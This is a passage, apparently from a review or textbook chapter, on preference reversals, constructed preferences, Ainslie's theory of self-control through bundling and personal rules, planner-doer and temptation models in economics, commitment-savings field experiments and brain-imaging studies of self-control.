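Inner conflict can also affect choices when the way people answer stays the same. In 1992 Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale. When the shop offered a popular Sony CD player for $99, 66% said they would buy it and 34% said they would wait to learn more about the various models. When it also offered a top-quality Aiwa for $169, 27% chose each player and 46% chose to wait. When the second player was instead an inferior Aiwa for $105, only 24% waited.

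No single ranking can explain why more people wait when a second good player is offered. Someone who prefers the Sony to waiting may switch to a better player when one is added, but has no reason to switch to waiting. Rankings that change from day to day can't explain it either, because on any given day an extra option gives no one a reason to switch to waiting. Tversky and Shafir argued that people look for a clear reason to choose, and that the two good players leave them torn between price and quality. The inferior Aiwa creates no such conflict, because the Sony is both cheaper and better.

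The expensive Aiwa might also have given the students a sensible reason to wait, since two good offers in one shop suggest that there is more to learn about CD players. This explanation works less well for another of the researchers' experiments, in which students earned $1.50 and could swap it for a prize. When the prize was a metal pen, 25% kept the money. When they could choose either the metal pen or two plastic ones, 53% kept the money, although keeping it taught them nothing about pens.

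Adding an option can also change which of the original ones people choose. Itamar Simonson and Tversky offered people $6 or an elegant Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. When they added a less attractive pen, hardly anyone chose it, but the share taking the Cross pen rose to 46%. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin later found that such effects largely disappear when people see or taste the options instead of reading numbers about them, so they may be less common in shops than in questionnaires.

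### Preferences made on the spot, or preferences reported with noise

Slovic and others concluded from results like these that people often construct their preferences when asked. On this view, someone pricing a long shot weighs competing considerations, such as the odds, the prize and the fear of a loss, instead of recalling a stored price. The question affects how much weight each consideration gets. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and treat measuring a preference as one way of changing it, which matters for AI systems that learn what people want by asking them.

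Alternatively, people may have stable preferences but report them with errors. Lichtenstein and Slovic ruled out slips that are equally likely in both directions, but pricing errors need not be equally likely. Suppose someone values the safe bet at $3.90 and the long shot at $3.50, and always chooses the bet they value more. 30% of the time, they can't work out a bet's price and name any sum between zero and the prize. A random price for the long shot will usually be too high, since it can be anything up to $16. This person will price the long shot above the safe bet 42% of the time. Someone who values the long shot at $4.30 instead will make the opposite mistake only 6% of the time. Noise alone can therefore produce a lopsided pattern, though in this example a weaker one than the 83% in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment.

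Shubatt and Yang (2024, revised August 2025) try to explain where the errors are largest. They propose that two options are easier to compare when they have similar features, or when one comes close to being better than the other in every way. A 99% chance of $4 is almost the same as $4 in cash, so it is easy to price. A 33% chance of $16 is hard to price because its prize is much larger than any reasonable price and its odds are much worse than those of cash. Shubatt and Yang use this idea to account for elicitation reversals, the effects of extra options, and the discount curves that Enke and colleagues traced to complexity.

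Their theory makes errors depend on the question, which brings it close to the idea of constructed preferences. The remaining disagreement is over whether people have a stable ranking that better questions could uncover. For simple bets they may well have one, since Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that 90% of reversals involved no circle of choices. But better measurement would have to remove a consistent bias as well as random error. The student in the interview priced the safe bet at 400 points every time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His prices for the long shot varied, but all were well above its average payoff of 385 points.

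In all these experiments, a person weighs odds against prizes, or price against quality, and the rate at which they trade one for the other changes with the question or the options offered. It is as if the shopper valued a point of kettle quality at £10 when choosing and £20 when naming a price. Such choices are inconsistent, but a single agent could make all of them if its rate of exchange changed or it had a poor grasp of probability. Someone who waits because two CD players are both tempting feels a conflict between motives, but neither motive acts strategically against the other.

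The reversals also show no signs of strategic conflict. The students who chose the safe bet did not try to stop themselves from overpricing the long shot an hour later, and nine of the 11 whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed an answer once they saw the contradiction. By contrast, smokers who see that buying cigarettes contradicts their wish to quit often keep buying them. The reversals would be evidence of separate agents if a gambler who knew about them paid the dealer never to ask for a price.

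## Self-control as bargaining between present and future selves

Unlike the gamblers who priced bets inconsistently, a person whose preference will reverse when a drink comes near has reason to guard against their later choice, because they can see the change coming and disapprove of it in advance. The American novelist John Cheever wrote in his journals that he woke at three in the morning full of guilt about his drinking, "And yet each noon I reach for the whiskey bottle." Scott-Kakures (2002), reviewing Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, uses Cheever to introduce the puzzle Ainslie set out to solve. Cheever could have paid someone to lock the whiskey away, but Ainslie wanted to explain how some people leave the bottle on the shelf, think about it at noon and still don't drink.

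### Interests that take turns

Ainslie describes a person as a population of interests. An interest is a set of habits and plans learned because they lead to a particular reward, so one person may have an interest in getting drunk and another in staying healthy. With hyperbolic discounting, the interest with the larger discounted reward changes over time, so the interest in health prevails while the drink is days away but loses once the drink is within reach. The conflict is only partial, since someone who wants to get drunk tonight usually also wants to be sober for most of the coming year. Ainslie calls this "limited warfare" and compares it to the rivalry between countries that compete but avoid using nuclear weapons.

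Whether an interest is far-sighted or short-sighted depends on which interest it conflicts with. Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, gives the example of an ill-advised practical joke. The joker must first overcome a wiser wish not to play it, and then resist the urge to spring it too soon. The wish to play the joke is the impulse in the first conflict and the reason for restraint in the second.

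### Adding up a series of choices

In the earlier choice between a drink worth 60 now and a clear head worth 100 a day later, a hyperbolic discount rate of 1 per day makes the drink worth 60 and the clear head 50 at the moment of choice. Suppose the same choice comes up every three days and the person decides for several evenings at once, which psychologists call bundling. The second drink is three days away and worth 60/4 = 15, while the second clear head is four days away and worth 100/5 = 20. The totals for drinking and abstaining are 75 and 70 over two evenings, 83.6 and 82.5 over three, and 89.6 and 91.6 over four. Someone who would drink if deciding about tonight alone would therefore rather abstain on all four evenings than drink on all four.

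The totals change because every later drink is more than half a day away, and at that distance the person values the clear head more than the drink. The person is no more patient than before and likes drink just as much.

Bundling has no effect on an exponential discounter. If δ is the share of value that survives each day, the total for abstaining divided by the total for drinking is

100δ(1 + δ³ + δ⁶ + …) / 60(1 + δ³ + δ⁶ + …) = δ/0.6

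The brackets cancel, so the ratio is the same for one evening or a hundred. Each cell in the table lists the total for drinking before the total for abstaining.

| Evenings decided together | Exponential, δ = 0.5 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | β–δ, β = 0.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 50 | 60, 50 | 60, 50 |
| 2 | 67.5, 56.3 | 75, 70 | 90, 100 |
| 3 | 68.4, 57.0 | 83.6, 82.5 | 120, 150 |
| 4 | 68.6, 57.1 | 89.6, 91.6 | 150, 200 |

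### Does the β–δ formula really fail?

Ainslie argues that economists chose the wrong curve for explaining self-control. He writes that β–δ curves predict the effect of bundling "so weakly that they could be said to contradict it." In the last column of the table, however, bundling two evenings is enough to make abstaining the better plan under a β–δ curve with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, while under the hyperbolic curve it takes four.

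His own example uses a much lower δ, 0.794 per unit of time. Each reward is 10, and they arrive every ten units, starting ten units from now, so the first is worth 1 today. Four such rewards are worth 1.11 in total, and no number of them is worth more than 1.12. A hyperbola that also values the first reward at 1 gives 2.15 for four rewards and 3.08 for ten. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a reward loses about a fifth of its value with every unit of delay, however distant it already is.

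The drinker's case depends on δ in the same way. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 per day, bundling three evenings is enough to make abstaining worth more than drinking, at 101.7 against 97.8. With δ = 0.8, the drinker still plans in advance to stay sober, but bundling never changes the choice at the moment of temptation, because even an endless series is worth about 91 for drinking and 82 for abstaining. Bundling can work only if δ is above about 0.84.

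Ainslie concedes in a note that a β–δ discounter whose δ is already high could bundle choices, but he argues that a high δ itself needs explaining, since infants discount steeply, and so do adults who want relief from an unpleasant noise. If people learn patience, a theory of self-control shouldn't take it for granted. That is a fair point about how children develop self-control, but it doesn't show that the β–δ formula describes adults badly, because an adult who loses 16% of a distant reward's value for each extra day of delay would hardly plan for next month. In 2004, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a theory of personal rules on the β–δ formula. In their theory, people remember past temptations poorly and judge their own willpower by their past actions.

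### Just this once

Deciding for all four evenings at once makes abstaining attractive, but a drinker at the bar can also plan to drink tonight and abstain afterward. The table shows how much the hyperbolic drinker values each plan tonight.

| | Abstains on the next three occasions | Drinks on the next three occasions |
|---|---|---|
| **Drinks tonight** | 101.6 | 89.6 |
| **Abstains tonight** | 91.6 | 79.6 |

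Drinking tonight is worth 10 more than abstaining, whatever happens later. But a person who reasons this way every time gets 89.6, less than the 91.6 from always abstaining. These payoffs have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When two people play the game repeatedly, cooperating can be the better choice because a player who betrays today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow.

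Ainslie argues that a person's present and future selves bargain with each other. Tonight's drinker can't make a binding agreement with next week's, but tonight's choice affects what the person expects to do next week. Suppose there are three later occasions, and the person will either abstain on all of them or drink on all of them. Later abstinence is worth 12 more than later drinking, while drinking tonight is worth 10 more than abstaining tonight. Abstaining tonight is therefore better only if it raises the chance of later abstinence by more than 10/12, or 83 percentage points. A longer series lowers this threshold. With ten later occasions, later abstinence is worth 24 more than later drinking, so a rise of 42 points is enough.

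In a thought experiment by Ainslie's colleague John Monterosso, a smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day, whatever she does now, so refusing the cigarette seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, whatever she does now, the cigarette seems harmless. She has a reason to refuse it only if her future smoking is still in doubt. Ainslie concludes that the choice matters to her as a precedent for her later choices.

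He has also played the game with a roomful of people, who took turns choosing either a dollar for themselves or ten cents for everyone present. Choosing the ten cents costs a player 90 cents, so the player gains money only if that choice leads more than nine later players to do the same.

### Rules, exceptions and bright lines

A personal rule is a policy that makes each choice a precedent for later choices of the same kind. Under the rule "No drink before nine in the evening", a person who drinks at noon today puts all their future sober afternoons at risk. Only the person's own expectation of keeping the rule enforces it, so the rule is vulnerable when they decide which choices count. A recovering alcoholic may argue that a drink on New Year's Eve doesn't predict what she will do the rest of the year, but she could use the same argument to exempt birthdays and Saturdays.

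An exception does no damage if the person still expects to keep the rule afterwards. A rule is therefore easier to keep when it follows a bright line, a boundary the person cannot move without noticing. There is a bright line between some smoking and none, but not between a reasonable dinner and slightly too much. Ainslie cites studies in which most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics stopped drinking, while only 5% of overweight dieters kept the weight off. The comparison fits his theory but is weak evidence for it, because dieters also have to cope with hunger.

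When an alcoholic who has been abstaining takes a drink, a sudden loss of control often follows, which therapists call the abstinence violation effect. In a 1977 experiment, people craved alcohol when they believed a drink contained it, whether or not it did, although many alcoholics blame a bodily reaction to the first drink. *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* (Ainslie, 2013) describes addiction as a kind of bankruptcy, in which a person has broken so many resolutions that no new one is believable enough to be worth keeping. Ainslie thinks this explains why Alcoholics Anonymous tells members to admit that they are helpless and to resolve to stay sober for one day at a time. The admission rules out bargaining over exceptions, and a promise for one day requires little trust in oneself.

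### What rules cost

Rules can make a person rigid. Ainslie describes a student who tries to speak up in class and loses her nerve. If she takes this as a sign that she can't overcome her shyness anywhere, she has a reason not to try again, and may decide "I can't talk in class" to protect her resolve in other situations. People who rely heavily on rules can become misers or workaholics, because spending money or taking an afternoon off feels like the start of losing control. They also have a motive to deceive themselves about whether they have broken a rule.

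Ainslie adds that following rules to secure a reward can spoil it. Pleasure depends on appetite, which has little time to build when someone obtains a reward efficiently and on schedule. He thinks people often choose goals that are harder than necessary in order to keep their appetite fresh. Scott-Kakures reports Ainslie's paradoxical conclusion that a person whose will becomes very good at securing rewards ends up enjoying them less.

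The side effects of personal rules matter to anyone who tries to learn what a person values. An observer who saw only a miser's savings record would find a stable rule and conclude that he prefers money to everything he could buy with it. But if Ainslie is right, the miser may want to spend money on a holiday and still fear that doing so would set a precedent.

### Bundling in the laboratory

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling on students in 2001. They first found a smaller, sooner sum of money that each student only just preferred to a larger, later one, then offered the same pair five times at intervals of several days. Some students chose separately each time, while others made one choice at the start that applied to all five. A third group also chose separately, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every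 time. Many more students took the larger reward when they chose for the whole series than when they simply chose each time, and the third group fell in between. The pattern was the same when the rewards were slices of pizza.

André Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues repeated the money experiment in 2010 with four choices, two weeks apart. Half the students were smokers. The smokers became more patient when they chose for the whole series or heard the suggestion, but the non-smokers did not. The review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* counted four bundling experiments by 2019, three of which found an effect.

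Ainslie and Monterosso found the same effect in rats in 2003. They let rats choose between a small amount of sugar water soon and a larger amount later. When the two options were about equally attractive, the rats took the larger amount more often if one choice settled the next three trials than if they chose on each trial. Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so the result suggests that adding up discounted rewards doesn't require a concept of willpower.

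Five payments are worth more in total than one, and people discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so the size of the bundles could explain some of the human results. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, avoided this problem by splitting fixed totals into instalments. They asked 252 American adults online to choose between $500 starting now and $1,000 starting after a delay, and adjusted the delay until the two options were about equally attractive. The money came in one, three or nine instalments, with the gap between instalments equal to the delay. Under the hyperbolic formula, someone who would wait one year for the single payment should accept a delay of about a year and a half with three instalments and nearly two and a half years with nine. People did accept longer delays with larger bundles. The average difference from the predictions was small and not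 statistically significant, but the results did not pass a stricter test of whether they were equivalent to the predictions. All the payments were hypothetical.

*Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports that bundling increased the weight cigarette smokers gave to delayed losses more than the weight they gave to delayed gains. Bundling may therefore be especially useful against smoking, since its main harms are in the distant future.

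These experiments are good evidence against exponential discounting, but the β–δ formula also predicts that bundling increases patience. Choosing for a whole series at once also doesn't show that people bargain with themselves, because the experimenter prevents them from changing their minds later. Only the test in which people choose freely after a hint that they are setting a precedent bears on bargaining. The effect there was modest, and some students may have taken the hint as advice. In 2019 two economists, Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann, asked 200 people to predict how much of a boring task they would do, on two occasions a week apart. People showed little awareness that falling short the first time could help them predict the second. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their predictions as resolutions. That may be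 so, but the experiment was a fair attempt to observe self-prediction and found very little.

### Can a later self punish an earlier one?

In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who betrays the other risks retaliation. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that this can't happen within one person, because Tuesday's drinker can't punish Monday's and has no motive to. Ainslie accepts that nobody retaliates, but argues that Monday's lapse gives Tuesday's drinker evidence that later selves won't cooperate, so abstaining on Tuesday looks like wasted effort. Monday's drinker therefore loses later cooperation, as a player who suffered retaliation would.

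The reply explains why a lapse does harm, but it does not answer another of Bratman's worries, which Scott-Kakures thinks is still pressing. A person who thinks "I abstained yesterday, so I will probably abstain today" is predicting their own behaviour, as an observer might, and a prediction is not a reason to act. Suppose Monday's choice only reveals how strong the drinker's will already is. Abstaining to get good news about oneself would then no more strengthen the will than holding a thermometer in cold water would bring down a fever.

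Ainslie's theory avoids this problem if the belief changes what happens next. An alcoholic who believes she will stay sober has more to lose by drinking, so the belief makes her more likely to abstain, and acting to preserve it helps cause her later abstinence. The experiment with disguised drinks is some evidence that beliefs about a lapse can affect behavior in this way.

In this view, the conflict is strategic. The present self gives something up to influence a later self with different preferences, who will have the same reason to influence the next one. "Bargaining" is a loose term for this, since no two of these selves exist at the same time and a later self can't offer an earlier one anything in return. The theory requires only one agent who knows that their preferences will shift predictably, not several agents in the mind at once.

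### Resolve, suppression and habit

People also resist temptation without thinking about precedents, for instance by looking away from the cake. Ainslie calls this suppression and distinguishes it from resolve, which means treating the present choice as a test case. He compares both to ways of saving an unpopular measure in a legislature. Resolve is like attaching the measure to a larger bill that most members want, and suppression is like holding the floor so that opponents can't speak. Suppression takes continuous effort and fails once the person weighs the options again. A resolve that the person is certain to keep may take no effort. For example, Orthodox Jews who smoke on weekdays but never on the Sabbath report no urge to smoke on that day.

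*Resolve is always effortful* (Massin and Gauchot, 2021) is one of twenty-six commentaries published with Ainslie's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Massin and Gauchot accept the distinction between resolve and suppression but argue that the Sabbath smokers are no longer using resolve, only a habit that their earlier resolve produced. Ainslie treats this as mostly a question of words, but he insists that such habits differ from routines like always putting on the left shoe first, which someone can change at will without losing anything. A person who runs every morning feels that they need an excuse to miss a day, and is secretly pleased when a storm provides one. Ainslie predicts that a few unexcused lapses will undo such a habit no matter how many times the person has run, whereas a habit that rested on repetition alone should survive them.

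Another commentary, *Willpower is overrated*, notes that people usually succeeded in resisting temptation in some studies of daily life, but less than half the time in another. Such surveys rarely ask how people resisted, so they can't show whether resolve works better than suppression.

Brain imaging might distinguish resolve from suppression. Suppression is associated with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, so if resolve makes suppression unnecessary, that region should be less active when a person relies on a rule. In a 2013 experiment, men could wait up to ten seconds for a more attractive erotic picture or see a less attractive one at once. The region was less active on trials where they had bound themselves in advance to wait. But that commitment was external, and when Ainslie wrote, nobody had yet scanned people relying on a rule of their own.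 He suggested scanning people who keep a strict rule only on some days, such as those who give up smoking for the Sabbath or meat on Fridays, while they face the same temptation on both kinds of day.

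## Planner-and-doer and dual-self models in economics

In Ainslie's theory, a present self can restrain later ones only through the precedent it sets. Several economists have instead modeled the person as also having a longer-lasting agent, who cares about every period of life and can restrain the impulsive agent. Others have kept a single agent and changed what it dislikes. These models are all written as equations, so one can work out what each predicts about saving, procrastination and paying to have fewer options.

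### A planner and a series of doers

Shefrin and Thaler (1977), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, compared a person to a firm. A planner, like the firm's owner, cares about satisfaction over a whole lifetime. A series of doers, like managers, each control spending for one period and care only about enjoying that period. The final version appeared in 1981, and Shefrin (2025) calls it the first formal economic model of a two-system approach to decisions. Unlike Socrates' drinker, the people in this model need not miscalculate. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) explained when Thaler won the Nobel prize, self-control problems can stop people carrying out the best plan even if they can work out what it is.

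A doer left alone spends everything within reach. The planner can make the doer feel guilty about spending, which leaves the doer free to respond to surprises but takes away some of the pleasure. The planner can also impose a rule, such as a pension contribution deducted before the doer receives the pay. A rule doesn't reduce the pleasure of spending, but it doesn't help when the boiler breaks and the savings are out of reach.

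Thaler and Shefrin's planner-doer model predicts that compulsory pensions raise total saving. Suppose someone saves £200 a month and then has to join a scheme that takes £100. If they were already saving as much as they wanted, they should cut their other saving to £100. Thaler and Shefrin predicted a smaller cut, because the scheme restrains the doer without relying on guilt.

### Selves that foresee their own weakness

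David Laibson's β–δ model has a separate self for each period and no planner. Each self gives everything later a weight of β and has to predict what later selves will do. In 1999 Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed how much behavior depends on these predictions. A naive person believes that their later selves will share their present preferences, while a sophisticated person foresees that those preferences will change.

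In one of their examples, someone has to miss one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. In another example, the person can see only one of these films. The table shows which Saturday each kind of person chooses if δ is 1.

| | Writes the report | Sees the film |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias (β = 1) | First | Fourth |
| Naive (β = 0.5) | Fourth | Third |
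| Sophisticated (β = 0.5) | Second | First |

The naive person compares a cost of 3 today with half of 5 next week and puts the report off. They delay again when comparing 5 with half of 8, and again when comparing 8 with half of 13, so they miss the best film. The sophisticated person knows on the second Saturday that another delay would last until the fourth. Since 5 is less than half of 13, they write the report that day.

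Foresight has the opposite effect when the activity is a treat. The sophisticated person knows they would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second they would choose 5 now over half of 8. On the first Saturday they therefore compare 3 now with half of 5, and take the worst film of the month. The naive person waits until the third Saturday because they wrongly expect to hold out for the fourth.

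On the evening before the first Saturday, both people want the report done the next day. The naive person expects to do it and so would pay nothing for a deadline, while the sophisticated person expects to delay and would pay for one. In this model, people buy commitment devices only if they have a self-control problem and know it. Laibson suggested that many people do this, without calling it commitment, by putting money into assets that are hard to sell.

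### A long-run self that pays for restraint

The game between β–δ selves often has several solutions, because what today's self does depends on what it expects tomorrow's self to do. In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) avoided this problem in most applications by returning to a long-lived agent. Their long-run self and short-run selves enjoy the same things, but each short-run self lives for one period and ignores the future. In every period, the long-run self can change the short-run self's preferences before the short-run self acts, but doing so lowers the utility of both. In the simplest version, this loss is γ times the difference between the utility of the most enjoyable option available and that of the option chosen.

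Suppose someone lives off their wealth, y, and gets satisfaction from spending equal to its logarithm. The short-run self would spend everything. If the person saves a share a instead, the cost of restraint is γ[log y − log((1 − a)y)], or −γ·log(1 − a). Weighing this cost and today's spending against future satisfaction, discounted at δ, gives the best share to save:

a = δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.9, a person who finds restraint effortless keeps 90% of their wealth each period, while a person with γ = 1 keeps 82%.

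The same person can avoid the cost of self-control by deciding how much to spend while at a bank. There is nothing to buy there, so the short-run self doesn't mind how much cash the long-run self withdraws. The long-run self takes out exactly what it wants to spend that evening, and the short-run self spends it all at a nightclub. If the person unexpectedly receives more cash at the nightclub, they spend the whole windfall when it is less than γ times the cash they brought. With $300 in their pocket and a γ of 0.35, they spend any windfall up to $105. They would save most of the same sum if it arrived in their bank account.

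Fudenberg and Levine use their dual-self model to explain a puzzle about risk that Rabin described. Suppose a person with any lifetime wealth below $350,000 would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. If one function of wealth governs all their choices, then at a wealth of $340,000 they must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670, which hardly anyone would. In the model, the person judges the small bet against the cash in their pocket. With $300, the bet leaves them with $200 or $405. Since 200 × 405 is less than 300 × 300, the average logarithm of their cash would fall, so they refuse. They judge the large bet against their whole wealth and accept it.

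At the nightclub, a β–δ person with β = 1/(1 + γ) would make the same choices, so a γ of one third matches the average β of 0.75 for rewards other than money. The model also doesn't need two selves. Because each short-run self responds predictably, the game has the same solution as a single person's problem of maximising enjoyment minus the cost of restraint. Fudenberg and Levine accept that their model could equally describe one self with two interacting subsystems. Ainslie objects that, if there really are two selves, it is unclear what stops the short-run self from taking back control of its own preferences.

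### One person who dislikes temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, start with one agent whose preferences never change. In the morning a woman would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger, but she knows that the hamburger will tempt her at lunchtime. Her preferences cover whole menus as well as meals. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max[v(y)]

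where x and y can be any meal on the menu. Here u is the value of a meal when she has no alternative, and v is how tempting it is. At lunchtime she picks the meal with the highest u + v. The difference between the v of the most tempting meal and the v of the one she picks is the cost of self-control.

Suppose a diner's vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, and her hamburger has u = 4 and v = 4. A menu with only the vegetarian meal is worth 10, and one with only the hamburger is worth 4. With both on the menu, she picks the vegetarian meal, because its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 8. But the menu is worth only 10 − 4 = 6, because the hamburger's v is subtracted. She would give up as much as 4 units of utility to eat somewhere without hamburgers, even though she wouldn't order one. If the hamburger's v were 8, she would order it, and the menu would be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu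 with only the hamburger.

Demand for commitment doesn't prove that a person has two selves. Someone with stable preferences who cares only about which meal they eat has no reason to pay for a shorter menu, but they may have one if resisting the tempting options is unpleasant. A man who gives a friend £50 to stop himself smoking may expect his later self to prefer smoking, or he may want to avoid a week of refusing cigarettes.

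Some of the models differ in what they predict people will pay to avoid. A sophisticated β–δ person gains nothing from removing an option they wouldn't choose, so paying to avoid a temptation they would have resisted doesn't fit that model. This behaviour fits both Gul and Pesendorfer's single-agent model and Fudenberg and Levine's dual-self model, since the simplest dual-self model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, show that, if the number of possible choices is finite, their model can reproduce all the behaviour of β–δ selves by making temptation so strong that the person always gives in.

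The models still differ on what is good for a person. In the β–δ model, removing the hamburger helps the morning self and may hurt the lunchtime self, while in Gul and Pesendorfer's model it makes the single agent better off. Economists who use the β–δ model usually side with the earlier self, so they may conclude that a cigarette tax helps smokers who would vote against it. Gul and Pesendorfer would take such a vote as evidence that the β–δ model is wrong.

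Gul and Pesendorfer's model assumes that a menu made by combining two others is no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) weakens this assumption to allow more kinds of temptation. For example, it allows for a dieter who can resist cake or crisps alone but finds a table with both worse than a table with either one.

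The cost of self-control may also rise faster than the temptation. Fudenberg and Levine infer this from an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, in which people remembering a long number chose cake over fruit salad more often than people remembering a short one. Suppose the cost is the square of the gap in temptation between the chosen meal and the most tempting one available. Let a salad, a burger and a fried platter be worth 10, 5 and 0, with temptations of 0, 2 and 4. Offered the salad and the burger, the person values them at 10 − 4 = 6 and 5, and takes the salad. Once the platter is also available, the salad is worth 10 − 16 = −6, the burger 5 − 4 = 1 and the platter 0, so they take the burger. No single ranking of meals can produce both choices. Noor and Takeoka argue in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control* (2015) that inner conflict can make choices inconsistent in this way.

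### Who pays for commitment?

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to test demand for commitment. The bank offered 710 clients an account that locked their savings until a date or balance they chose. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so its main attraction was the lock, and 202 clients (28%) opened one. In an earlier survey, some clients had been impatient about a one-month wait starting now but patient about the same wait six months away. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, though the estimate is imprecise. Men showed no clear difference.

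After a year, the average savings of clients who received the offer, including those who declined it, had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of a control group, a difference equal to about four fifths of what they had at the start. Clients left the money in 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date. But half of the accounts held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. The average gain was also not significantly larger than in a group that the bank had only encouraged to save, although more of the clients with the offer increased their savings.

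The lock could also have kept relatives from using the savings. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that the offer led married women with little bargaining power at home to spend 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. Some of the demand for the lock may therefore reflect conflict between spouses rather than within one person.

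Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) ran a cleaner test, in which the same bank invited smokers to pay money into an account for six months and then take a urine test. The bank returned the money without interest to those who passed and gave the other deposits to charity. Only 11% of smokers accepted, and they deposited 550 pesos on average, about a fifth of a month's income. In a surprise test after a year, with no money at stake, smokers offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which 9% to 15% had quit. But 66% of those who signed up failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. *When Commitment Fails* reports a similar problem with a savings plan for people on low incomes, who chose their own penalties for missing a payment. Average savings rose a lot, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money.

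Failures like these are consistent with people being only partly aware of their weakness, but some of those who sign up may not be seeking restraint at all. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 gym members a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 only if they visited the gym a certain number of times in four weeks. Someone who doesn't want to bind themselves should take the unconditional money, since they can still visit as often as they like. Yet 64% chose the conditional payment when it required 8 visits, 49% when it required 12 and 32% when it required 16. The researchers also offered a choice between the unconditional $80 and $80 only if members went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% chose the condition, and about half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less.

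Few people can want to commit to both more and less exercise at once. Carrera and colleagues suggest that some gym members misjudged the offers or felt pressure to accept them. Telling members how often they had actually gone, and that people at the gym tended to overestimate this, reduced demand for contracts to go more often. People who recognize their weakness may also realize that they could miss the target and lose $80. The researchers estimated that the contracts left those who took them worse off by $8 to $19 on average.

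The same experiment contains better evidence that people want to influence their later selves. Someone who expects to visit eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. Members valued such payments at more than their expected visits would justify, as if each additional visit were worth $1.78 to $3.00 to them on top of the money. This shows some awareness of a self-control problem, but the people who showed the most awareness were no more likely to take the contracts.

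### One valuation system or two?

Fudenberg and Levine cited brain imaging in support of their dual-self model. In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004), McClure, Laibson and colleagues scanned people choosing between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Parts of the limbic system, which has a role in emotion and reward, were more active when one of the rewards was available immediately. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were equally active whatever the delay. When these cortical areas were relatively more active than the limbic ones, people tended to choose the later reward. McClure and colleagues interpreted this as evidence of two systems, which fits the idea of a planner and a doer.

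In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found evidence for a single system. They estimated each person's discount curve from their choices and looked for brain activity that followed it. Activity in the supposedly impatient areas tracked the value the person placed on a reward, including rewards months away. People usually place a higher value on choices that include an immediate reward, so an area that tracks value would appear to respond to immediacy. As Ainslie points out, if all the valuation areas discount delayed rewards at the same rate, there is no separate impatient chooser for the planner to restrain.

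In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel studied self-control by scanning the brains of dieters as they chose foods. In all of them, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the value of the food. This activity reflected both health and taste in dieters who often turned down tasty but unhealthy food, but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people resisted such food, and seemed to alter the value signal. This looks more like a single valuation with an adjustable weight on health than like two agents. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, although they did not rate those rewards as more attractive. Disrupting the region gives better evidence than scanning it that it helps people act on their valuations.

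In 2022, Cendri Hutcherson and Anita Tusche questioned whether the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex restrains impulses. They used a model in which evidence for each option builds up until one of them wins. It predicted activity in the region in three imaging experiments on food and generosity. It also predicted that when people deliberately focused on health or on other people's needs, the region would be more active during indulgent or selfish choices. This pattern appeared in the scans, and it is hard to explain if the activity reflects a planner holding back a doer.

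### Does willpower run out?

Some of these models assume that restraint draws on a limited store. Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998 that all acts of self-control use up one resource, an idea known as ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, students who had to eat radishes while resisting fresh chocolate biscuits gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for students who ate the biscuits. A 2010 review of 198 tests of ego depletion estimated the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations.

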